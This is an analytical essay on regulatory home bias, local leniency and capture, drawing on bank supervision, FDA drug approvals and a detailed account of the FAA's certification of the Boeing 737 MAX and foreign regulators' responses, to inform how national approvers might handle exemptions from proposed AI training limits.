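# Do national regulators favor domestic firms? Evidence from aircraft, banks and drugs, and what it predicts for AI training exemptions

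## What regulatory home bias means and how it can be tested

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the training of advanced AI. Such an agreement would probably allow exceptions, and somebody would have to decide who gets one. If a country's own agency decided for the country's own firms, it would know them best, but it might also go easy on them. No agency has done this job for AI yet, but national regulators have spent decades approving aircraft, supervising banks and licensing drugs, and there is a fair amount of research on how they treated domestic firms.

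Training turns data into a working AI model. Developers usually measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and a training limit caps that number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what they estimate went into the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Other proposals are looser. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four name a cap, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a low cap would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same amount of computation. A training exemption permits training that the limit would otherwise forbid, for instance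 to build a medical system. A national approver is a state body that decides on exemption requests from firms in its own jurisdiction. Training limits and exemptions are still only proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

### Home bias, local leniency and capture

The suspicion that a national agency will favor its own firms covers three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

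A regulator shows home bias if it treats a domestic firm more favorably than a comparable foreign firm. Researchers can test for this by comparing how the same regulator treats domestic and foreign firms. The main difficulty is finding comparable firms, since the foreign firm may be larger, make a better product or know less about the local paperwork.

Local leniency means that a regulator close to a firm is softer on it than a more distant regulator applying the same rules. Researchers can test for it by comparing two regulators' verdicts on the same firm, or on similar firms assigned to different regulators for reasons unrelated to the firms' condition.

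Local leniency and home bias can occur separately. Port inspectors who overlook rust on every ship, whatever its flag, may be more lenient than inspectors from the capital, but they have no home bias. The distinction has some practical importance for AI because a national approver would mostly see applications from firms in its own jurisdiction, so there might be hardly any foreign applicants to compare them with. The main question would be whether it approves training that an international body would refuse under the same rules. Evidence of local leniency therefore bears more directly on that question than evidence of home bias does.

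Home bias is also not universal. Huang (2005), in *Are Foreign Firms Privileged By Their Host Governments?*, used a survey of more than 10,000 firms in 81 countries and found that foreign-owned firms reported lighter regulation than the average domestic firm. One possible reason is that foreign investors can move their money elsewhere. Foreign-owned firms reported no such advantage over politically connected domestic firms. The survey records firms' own impressions and the paper is a preliminary draft, so I would not rely on the size of the effect. The difference between connected and unconnected domestic firms still matters, because the leading AI developers would presumably be well connected.

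Forbearance, a related term, means knowingly leaving a rule unenforced, or reading it generously, to spare a firm, whatever the supervisor's motive for sparing it. For example, a bank supervisor might let a bank carry a doubtful loan at full value. *Supervising failing banks* (2026), a set of slides on American bank supervision, lists forbearance and delay among the standing criticisms of supervisors, along with the opposite complaint that they restrict credit too much.

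Regulatory capture, by contrast, is a claim about causes. It means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees because of pressure, career ties, a shared outlook or dependence on the industry's information. Capture could explain home bias or local leniency, but finding either one does not establish capture.

### Stigler's theory and the objection to it

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, did much to make the idea famous. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. Industries want things only a state can provide, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and enforced prices. They can often get them because voters cannot vote on every measure, and each voter loses little from any one of them.

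Stigler's main statistical example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where the average railroad haul was longer, because trucks competed less with trains there. They also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where the roads were better. This pattern is consistent with railroad influence, but good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavy trucks. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence. They capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

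Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars in this tradition infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so this method will almost always find a winner. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission regulating the railroads would come to share the industry's view as it grew older. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it is only evidence of what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

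Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to show it wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry deliberately worked for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

This standard is strict and excludes a regulator who gradually adopts the industry's way of thinking without anyone intending it, which the broader definition above would count. The American case they consider closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, as Stigler pointed out, had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they call the proof of industry intent elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture. I think that concession matters because a firm that pressures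 its regulator has good reason not to write it down, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence of innocence.

Two of their refinements apply to AI. First, capture comes in degrees, and a partly captured regulator can still do more good than no regulator. Second, capture can create rules or weaken them, and they call the weakening corrosive capture. Stigler's industries mostly wanted rules that kept rivals out. An AI firm with a training exemption would get both benefits, because the limit would no longer bind the firm but would still bind its competitors.

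### What else could make a regulator lenient

Suppose a national agency does turn out to be softer on firms at home. Apart from capture there are at least five explanations.

One possible cause of home bias is concern for the local economy. Closing a bank in a town with high unemployment will probably make unemployment worse, so a supervisor may hold off even if no banker has asked. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal examiners of American banks. Of the possible causes of state examiners' leniency that it tested, local unemployment had the largest effect.

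Another possibility is that the harm falls abroad. Beck, Todorov and Wagner, in *Supervising cross-border banks*, show that foreign deposits, foreign assets and foreign shareholders each distort a national supervisor's incentives to intervene in a troubled bank, though the distortions can offset one another. When depositors live abroad, more of the harm from closing a bank too late falls outside the supervisor's country, and when shareholders live abroad, so does more of the harm from closing it too early. A dangerous training run would be an extreme case of the foreign-depositor problem, because most of the potential victims would live outside the country that approved it. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, conclude from a simple model that supervision above the national level is more likely to be worthwhile when failures do more damage across borders and when countries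 face similar costs from them.

Regulators may also be lenient because they lack staff or skill, and Agarwal and colleagues found significant evidence for this too. An agency with too few examiners misses problems, but it should miss them at foreign firms as well, so a shortage can produce local leniency without home bias.

Dependence on the firm's information is harder to classify. A regulator may have to judge a product from tests that the manufacturer designed and ran, as was largely the case with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. If the regulator gradually adopts the firm's view of what the tests mean, that is capture in the broad sense, but a regulator that errs because the firm left out a bad result has been misled rather than captured.

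Finally, an agency's familiarity with a firm can make a quick approval reasonable. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1979 and 2000. Bigger firms waited less, and between 30 and 55 percent of their advantage came from the agency's familiarity with them, which the researchers measured mainly by how many drugs a firm had submitted before. They found no consistent evidence that political clout explained the advantage. An official who has read twenty applications from a company knows how carefully it works and has less to find out. Where domestic firms are the regular applicants, this will look like home bias. The effect is not always harmless, because by the researchers' reasoning a familiar firm can be approved faster than a less familiar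 one even if its safety record is slightly below average.

The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. Limits on officials taking industry jobs would reduce capture but would not influence an official who worries about local unemployment. More examiners would help an understaffed agency. Moving the decision to an international body would address harm abroad and attachment to the local economy, but it could make regulators more dependent on firms for information.

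Leniency is also easier to find than to explain. Agarwal and colleagues reported that some state examiners were more lenient than federal ones in both the January 2012 and April 2013 versions of their paper, but they changed their explanation for the differences among states. In 2012 they named capture by local industry as a partial explanation. In 2013 they instead stressed the local economy and resources, and reported no support for the "revolving door", the movement of officials into industry jobs.

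### How researchers test for leniency

An accident inquiry gives the most direct evidence of a regulator's motives, because investigators can often compel testimony and read internal messages. If a footbridge collapses and an inquiry finds that the city engineer skipped a load test after the builder complained about delays, that is good evidence of why the engineer was lenient. But one inquiry cannot show how common such leniency is, because nobody investigated the bridges that stayed up. It also does not establish home bias, because the engineer may have skipped the test for foreign builders too.

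Comparing countries helps with that. Suppose ten countries adopt the same limit on lead in paint, and each country's laboratory passes local brands that the other nine fail. Carelessness could explain this pattern at one laboratory, but the same pattern at all ten would be hard to explain without home bias. Real cases are harder to interpret because countries also differ in wealth, laws and the condition of their industries.

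A difference-in-differences study uses a reform that affects some firms and leaves others alone. Suppose a country moves its large dairies from local inspectors to a national office, while small dairies stay with the local inspectors. Citations for poor hygiene rise from 4 to 9 per 100 large dairies. Among small dairies they rise from 3 to 5, perhaps because of a hot summer. The estimated effect of the move is the difference between the two changes:

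(9 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 3 extra citations per 100 dairies.

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally. It gives the right answer only if large and small dairies would have followed the same trend without the reform. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar trends before the reform.

One test compares how two regulators rate the same firm when they take turns examining it. Suppose city and national inspectors visit a restaurant in alternate years, and over time the city inspectors give it an average of 92 points and the national inspectors 84. This comparison is nearly as good as having both inspect on the same day, as Agarwal and colleagues explain for banks, provided that a fixed calendar decides who comes, regardless of the kitchen's condition. If the cook cleans more thoroughly before the national visit, the true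 gap is larger than 8 points. Finding out which inspectors are right would require separate evidence on whether the restaurants that the city graded generously later made more people ill.

The simplest method is to compare approval rates. Suppose a drug agency approves 80 of 100 domestic applications and 60 of 100 foreign ones. The gap could come from home bias or from differences in who applied and what they submitted, so it is weak evidence of bias on its own.

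### How selection misleads

If an agency receives 100 applications from domestic firms and 20 from foreign firms and approves 70 percent of each, it approves 70 domestic products and 14 foreign ones. Counting approvals would show domestic firms ahead by five to one because foreign firms applied less often, even though the agency treated both groups alike.

Comparing approval rates removes that error but can introduce another. Applying abroad is expensive, so foreign firms may submit only their best products. An unbiased agency might then approve 90 percent of foreign applications and 70 percent of domestic ones. An agency that approved 70 percent of both would look fair while rejecting good foreign products. If foreign firms expect unfair treatment and never apply, approval records will not show the bias.

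Most earlier studies of FDA drug review looked only at approved drugs. When Carpenter and colleagues included unapproved drugs, the estimated effect of firm size on review time rose by more than 250 percent. Their data still left out drugs that companies abandoned before submitting them, and they suspect that much of the agency's influence is on those drugs. They also found that foreign firms waited about two months less than American firms. This counts against a simple capture theory, but it does not quite rule out home bias, because the foreign firms may have been submitting better drugs.

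Firms can also sometimes choose their regulator. American banks choose between a state and a national charter, which determines who supervises them. If banks under one supervisor look weaker, the supervisor may have been lax, or weak banks may have sought out a lax supervisor. A fixed rotation of examiners avoids this problem for the banks it covers, because neither the bank nor the examiner picks the year. An AI developer with data centers in several countries might similarly be able to choose its approver, and researchers would have no rotation to help them separate the two explanations.

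## The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, Congress and the US Transportation Department investigated how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved a dangerous design. Many of their findings concern delegation, in which a regulator authorizes a firm's own employees to carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.

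### How the FAA certifies an airliner

Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA has to approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Further certificates cover the factory and each aircraft. After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed five aviation experts to review the FAA's certification process, and their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes the steps. The manufacturer briefs the agency on the design and applies for a certificate. The two agree on which regulations apply, and the manufacturer submits plans for showing, through analyses, inspections and tests, that the aircraft meets each of them. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft, and at the end a board checks that nothing in the plans is outstanding. The manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The process usually takes five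 to eight years.

In January 2012 Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's type certificate, first issued in 1967, instead of applying for a new one for the MAX. For an amended certificate, the agency examines only what has changed and whatever the changes affect. A changed part can sometimes follow older rules if the FAA accepts that the newest ones would add little safety or be impractical. Boeing obtained such an exception for a crew-alerting system that has been common on newly certified airliners since 1982. The system helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The agency issued the amended certificate on March 8, 2017.

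### Who does the checking

FAA employees do only a small part of certification work. According to the agency's data, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA its power to delegate, and Boeing employees already did some of the certification work on the 707 airliner in the 1950s. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individuals. Some worked for the manufacturer and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which took full effect in 2009. Under this program, the FAA authorizes a whole company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. A company with enough experience can choose the unit's members with very little FAA involvement.

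Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, who were called "authorized representatives" during the MAX's certification. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them, although their job was to represent the FAA. They also had less direct contact with the agency than their predecessors. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between them and the FAA's technical experts, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached those experts.

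Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate more. In 2012 it required the agency to work with industry on problems in the certification process, including the agency's inconsistent readings of its own regulations. The FAA set up a committee to do this, co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation program. On the committee's advice, the FAA decided to improve and expand delegation. In 2018 Congress required progress toward "full utilization" of delegation. The Special Committee traces this requirement to the FAA's admission that it had neither the resources nor the ability to keep up with changing technology. Letting designees handle routine tasks would free FAA staff for new and dangerous ones. The Special Committee also points out that slow certification delays American products and so affects the industry's competitiveness.

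The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities that examined the MAX's flight controls. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, which meant about one engineer for every 60 authorized representatives. Two technical employees covered each Boeing model. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and other staff complained that the office was concentrating on Boeing's certification needs and putting little into oversight. Unions have an interest in asking for more staff, but the Transportation Department's inspector general had raised a similar concern in 2015. He reported that the FAA had no adequate way to determine how many people oversight required, and that its findings about delegated companies often concerned minor matters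 such as paperwork errors.

The program was meant to let manufacturers take over well-understood, low-risk work while the FAA kept anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, the inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Special Committee gives a different starting figure, 35 of 93 certification plans, and says the division changed as the FAA gained confidence in the design and in Boeing. Delegating more toward the end of a project can be reasonable, since the agency may have settled the difficult questions by then, but it is risky if the manufacturer can still change the design without the right people at the agency noticing.

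### MCAS

This happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is flight-control software. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing developed MCAS to compensate. The software relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

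The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes this design as contrary to an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering principles. An authorized representative at Boeing asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

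In June 2013 Boeing employees also agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement for the MAX. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million on sales to Southwest alone. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that computer-based training would be enough.

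In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it move the stabilizer farther at low speed, because the MAX had to meet FAA requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers, later told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

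Boeing also assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would recognize and correct an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". One slow reaction does not show how long pilots take on average, but a test pilot would presumably respond faster than an airline pilot who had never heard of the system. Boeing evidently regarded the result as important, because it appeared in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the FAA. Boeing maintained that it had no obligation to share the documents, and the House investigators accept that no rule required it to.

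### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency had already sent pilots an emergency directive that did not name MCAS. Boeing and the FAA agreed that MCAS needed changes but judged that the risk did not justify going beyond that directive, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

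On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. False sensor readings had again triggered MCAS, which activated four times during the flight. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### What the House committee found

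The House committee published its report, written by its Democratic majority staff, in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The staff blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and grossly insufficient oversight, and attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

One party's staff wrote the report, so it warrants some caution, especially about its adjectives and its explanations of motive. But its factual claims mostly rest on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents, and the other party also criticized both organizations. Senate Commerce Committee staff, under Republican chairman Roger Wicker, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the agency was deciding whether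 the MAX could return to service.

Besides the 2013 plan for describing MCAS and the simulator result, the House Transportation Committee documented two other cases in which authorized representatives failed the FAA. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had counteracted the pilot's adjustments, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. The crews of both aircraft that later crashed faced repeated activations after faulty readings.

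The remaining case involved an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert was inoperative on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing reported the problem to its software supplier in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but its acting administrator confirmed that Boeing had to deliver every MAX with a working one because it was part of the approved design. When the committee published its report, it knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing. That looks like forbearance, although the committee did not establish why the FAA held back.

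House staff acknowledge that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. The program left a great deal to the judgment of people whose careers depended on Boeing. In Boeing's own survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The FAA knew about the conflict of interest more than a year before it certified the MAX. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing under way, which had found that some employees assigned to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The agency settled all 13 for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing did not improve. It also required the two people at the top of Boeing's delegation unit to stop advocating for the company. When the settlement took effect in January 2016, the FAA was still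 delegating tasks to that unit.

Career officials documented cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, overruled agency specialists who had judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and not compliant with regulations. One case involved a rudder cable on the MAX, and another lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. These cases are better evidence of the agency's attitude than MCAS is, because the specialists understood these designs well enough to object to them. But managers can have good reasons for overruling specialists, and a few cases do not show how often they did it to please Boeing.

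A contractor surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only about a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed replied, and those with grievances may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be much lower. The complaints seem to have been mainly about senior management, since 71 percent of respondents believed their immediate manager supported safety, and the contractor concluded that the way senior leaders handled industry pressure was central to the problem.

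### The inspector general's findings

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the FAA and does not answer to either party's congressional staff. In February 2021 it published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the second of two reports on the MAX. The OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process was inadequate. The FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in existing models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Engineers in the FAA office that oversees Boeing still had difficulty combining oversight with certification work, and the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent.

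The finding that everyone followed the process seems to conflict with the House committee's claim that the single-sensor design violated an FAA requirement. The FAA began an internal review in January 2019 but never finished it. According to Aviation Week, the draft found that Boeing had complied with all certification requirements, but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty.

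If the FAA followed its own procedures, Boeing could get MCAS approved without anyone bending a rule. That makes deliberate favoritism a less likely explanation for the approval, though capture remains possible if industry had shaped the procedures. A Boeing employee helped lead the committee whose advice prompted the FAA to expand delegation. But Congress had ordered that review, and the delegation program was already several years old, so industry influence can explain only part of the result.

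### The case for the FAA

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. It said it had already made substantial progress on reforms (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*, Reuters). Its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, had conceded in May 2019 that Boeing and the agency should have classified MCAS as critical to safety.

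Elwell also defended the agency's wider record, telling foreign regulators that month that American airlines had carried seven billion passengers in ten years with one passenger death. The Special Committee reports that deaths on American carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This large improvement counts against the idea that the agency generally neglects safety. It is less useful for judging the MAX, because both aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that eight of the 346 people who died were Americans. But the FAA had little reason to expect the harm to fall abroad, since American airlines were flying the MAX too.

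The Special Committee gave the fullest defense of the certification itself. It concluded that the FAA had followed its regulations and had decided appropriately what to delegate. It noted that Boeing and the FAA had both tested MCAS in flight, and that the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the flight controls until it had reviewed them for several years. The experts it consulted agreed that applying for a new type certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. The rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical failure and human error. Boeing and the FAA had determined that an MCAS malfunction would look to pilots like runaway stabilizer trim, an emergency for which they already had training and a checklist.

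Some evidence supports this last point. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction, and its crew landed safely after cutting power to the stabilizer. But they needed a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, to work out what was wrong.

The Special Committee aimed to improve the process rather than find fault. It called its approach collaborative and relied heavily on briefings from Boeing and the FAA. It also described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, much as Boeing employees had decided to do in 2013. That description may be accurate, but a reviewer who starts from it has less reason to ask whether MCAS deserved closer scrutiny. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and delegated it later, but disagreed with the Special Committee about how much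 the agency had understood. It thought FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known the details of the system.

The Special Committee is more persuasive on why the FAA delegates at all. The agency's certification branch had about 1,340 employees, compared with roughly 7,500 designees across the industry. Between 2013 and 2017 it issued more than 4,000 supplemental type certificates, besides working on new designs and aircraft already in service. If its own staff had to check everything, new designs would face long delays. Hiring more people would solve only part of the problem, because engineers who leave industry for the agency gradually lose touch with the latest technology. Canada and the European Union also delegate certification work, and the House investigators did not propose that the FAA stop delegating.

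Even so, a shortage of staff is a good reason to use Boeing's engineers, but a weaker one for letting Boeing choose them and filter their contact with the FAA. Before 2005, the FAA already used Boeing's engineers, but it appointed them itself and dealt with them directly. The change saved FAA staff some further time but deprived the agency of information it needed. The Special Committee wanted to keep delegation, but it also recommended that the FAA deal with undue pressure on company units and clarify when their members could talk directly to FAA specialists.

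### What the case can establish

There is strong evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing for information and had too few people to check it. These problems affected the 787 as well as the MAX. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide in 2013 after two battery fires, and American accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the most severe effects of a fire and that the FAA's review had not caught the omission. There is also good evidence that FAA managers gave way to Boeing on some safety questions, but less evidence of how often.

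This probably amounts to capture under the broad definition. Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition also requires proof of intent, and Boeing's intentions are unusually well documented. In March 2017, its chief technical pilot for the 737 promised colleagues that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. But Boeing got its way on MCAS largely by omitting information, so in that case the FAA looks more like an agency that Boeing misled than one that had come to serve it. The decisions to overrule specialists fit the stricter definition better.

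None of this establishes home bias, because nobody compared the FAA's treatment of Boeing with its treatment of a foreign manufacturer. The House investigators looked only at Boeing's delegation program, not at those of other American firms. The FAA might have been just as trusting with Airbus, Boeing's European rival. The Special Committee notes that the type certificate for the Airbus A320 family has had 43 amendments and the 737's only 13. That shows that amending an old certificate is normal, but not how closely anyone examined the amendments. A proper comparison would be difficult because European authorities certify Airbus aircraft first and the FAA then validates their decision, whereas the FAA has to certify Boeing's designs from the beginning.

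Boeing may have received special treatment, though not because it was American. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noticed that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept some of the MAX's certification plans on the agency's behalf. This did not seem to be common practice with other delegated companies, though the panel had not checked them exhaustively. If the panel was right, the FAA trusted Boeing more than it trusted other firms under the same program, perhaps because of Boeing's long experience with delegation. Carpenter and colleagues found a similar advantage for familiar companies in drug approval.

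The concern for competitiveness is more specific to domestic firms. An agency that worries about how soon American aircraft reach the market has a reason to hurry Boeing's applications but not Airbus's. This gives the FAA a plausible motive for home bias, though the investigations did not test whether the agency acted on it. Local leniency is easier to examine because foreign authorities also had to decide whether the MAX could fly in their countries, and none of them had an office in Seattle working with Boeing every day.

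## How foreign aviation authorities treated the 737 MAX, and what became of delegation

Foreign authorities had no say in how the FAA delegated work to Boeing, but they approved the MAX almost as readily as the FAA did. They did so through validation, in which one country's authority reviews and accepts another's approval. This spares each country from repeating years of certification work. Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, describes validation as "an independent review focused on safety and public interest", according to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026). In practice the review could be slight. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the news agency that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX.

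The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) seems to have looked more closely, but only at parts of the aircraft. A safety agreement between the EU and the United States had governed its role since May 2011, and EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, said the agreement had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says its team concentrated on the main new features it had been told about, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules. Nobody had adequately presented MCAS, the software behind both crashes, to EASA as either new or critical. EASA validated the MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it.

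Silence about MCAS explains only part of what EASA missed, because EASA also missed problems in areas it had chosen to examine. Its original checks covered the rules on electrical wiring and the handling of unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, it found that the wires controlling the stabilizer were too close together to meet those rules, so a fault in one bundle could have moved the stabilizer without a command. It also found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do at once.

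### The groundings of March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, EASA followed the FAA's lead, endorsing its emergency directive on November 7, 2018, the day the FAA issued it. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, 2019, several foreign authorities stopped waiting for the FAA. On March 11, China's authority ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the MAX. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and pilot training. EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe on March 12, including those of foreign airlines, because technical evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes.

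| Authority | Suspended MAX flights | Allowed them again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021 (passenger flights resumed in January 2023) |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

Brazil also cleared the MAX before EASA did, and Britain cleared it the same day as EASA, according to Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*.

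FAA officials later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data before deciding whether to ground the MAX. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that their emails from the time support this. But some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding it during the investigation because the accidents looked alike. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said this analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days if nothing changed, NBC San Diego reported. The inspector general concluded that waiting for data was the FAA's normal practice but called its processes outdated, according to CNN (2023).

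The FAA seems to have followed its usual procedure, which is some evidence against special treatment for Boeing in those three days. But the procedure itself gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt, because passengers bore the risk until detailed crash data arrived. EASA acted on less detailed data. To show home bias, we would need to know how long the FAA would have waited if Airbus had built the aircraft, and two such similar crashes of a new model are too rare to allow a comparison.

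### What EASA checked before the MAX returned

On April 1, 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would examine more than Boeing's changes to MCAS. According to Wings Magazine, EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return. Investigators had to understand the accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve the design changes and make them mandatory, crews needed adequate training, and EASA had to complete an independent review of the wider design. That review covered the flight controls and connected systems such as the displays, alerts and autopilot. EASA pilots flew test flights and simulator sessions, and its staff audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer.

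EASA required new software that would stop a single faulty sensor from causing the kind of dive that led to both crashes. It also required changes to the stabilizer wiring, a working alert for conflicting readings from the angle-of-attack sensors, practical training for pilots, and a flight without passengers before each 737 MAX returned to service.

EASA based some restrictions on its own tests. It barred the MAX from one type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not adequately tested how sensor failures affected accuracy and EASA's simulator results did not fully meet its standard. It also changed the minimum height for using the autopilot to give pilots one second to notice a problem, instead of the half-second assumed in the original validation. Boeing agreed to make the angle-of-attack data more reliable, first on a later variant, the 737-10, and then on MAX aircraft already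 in service.

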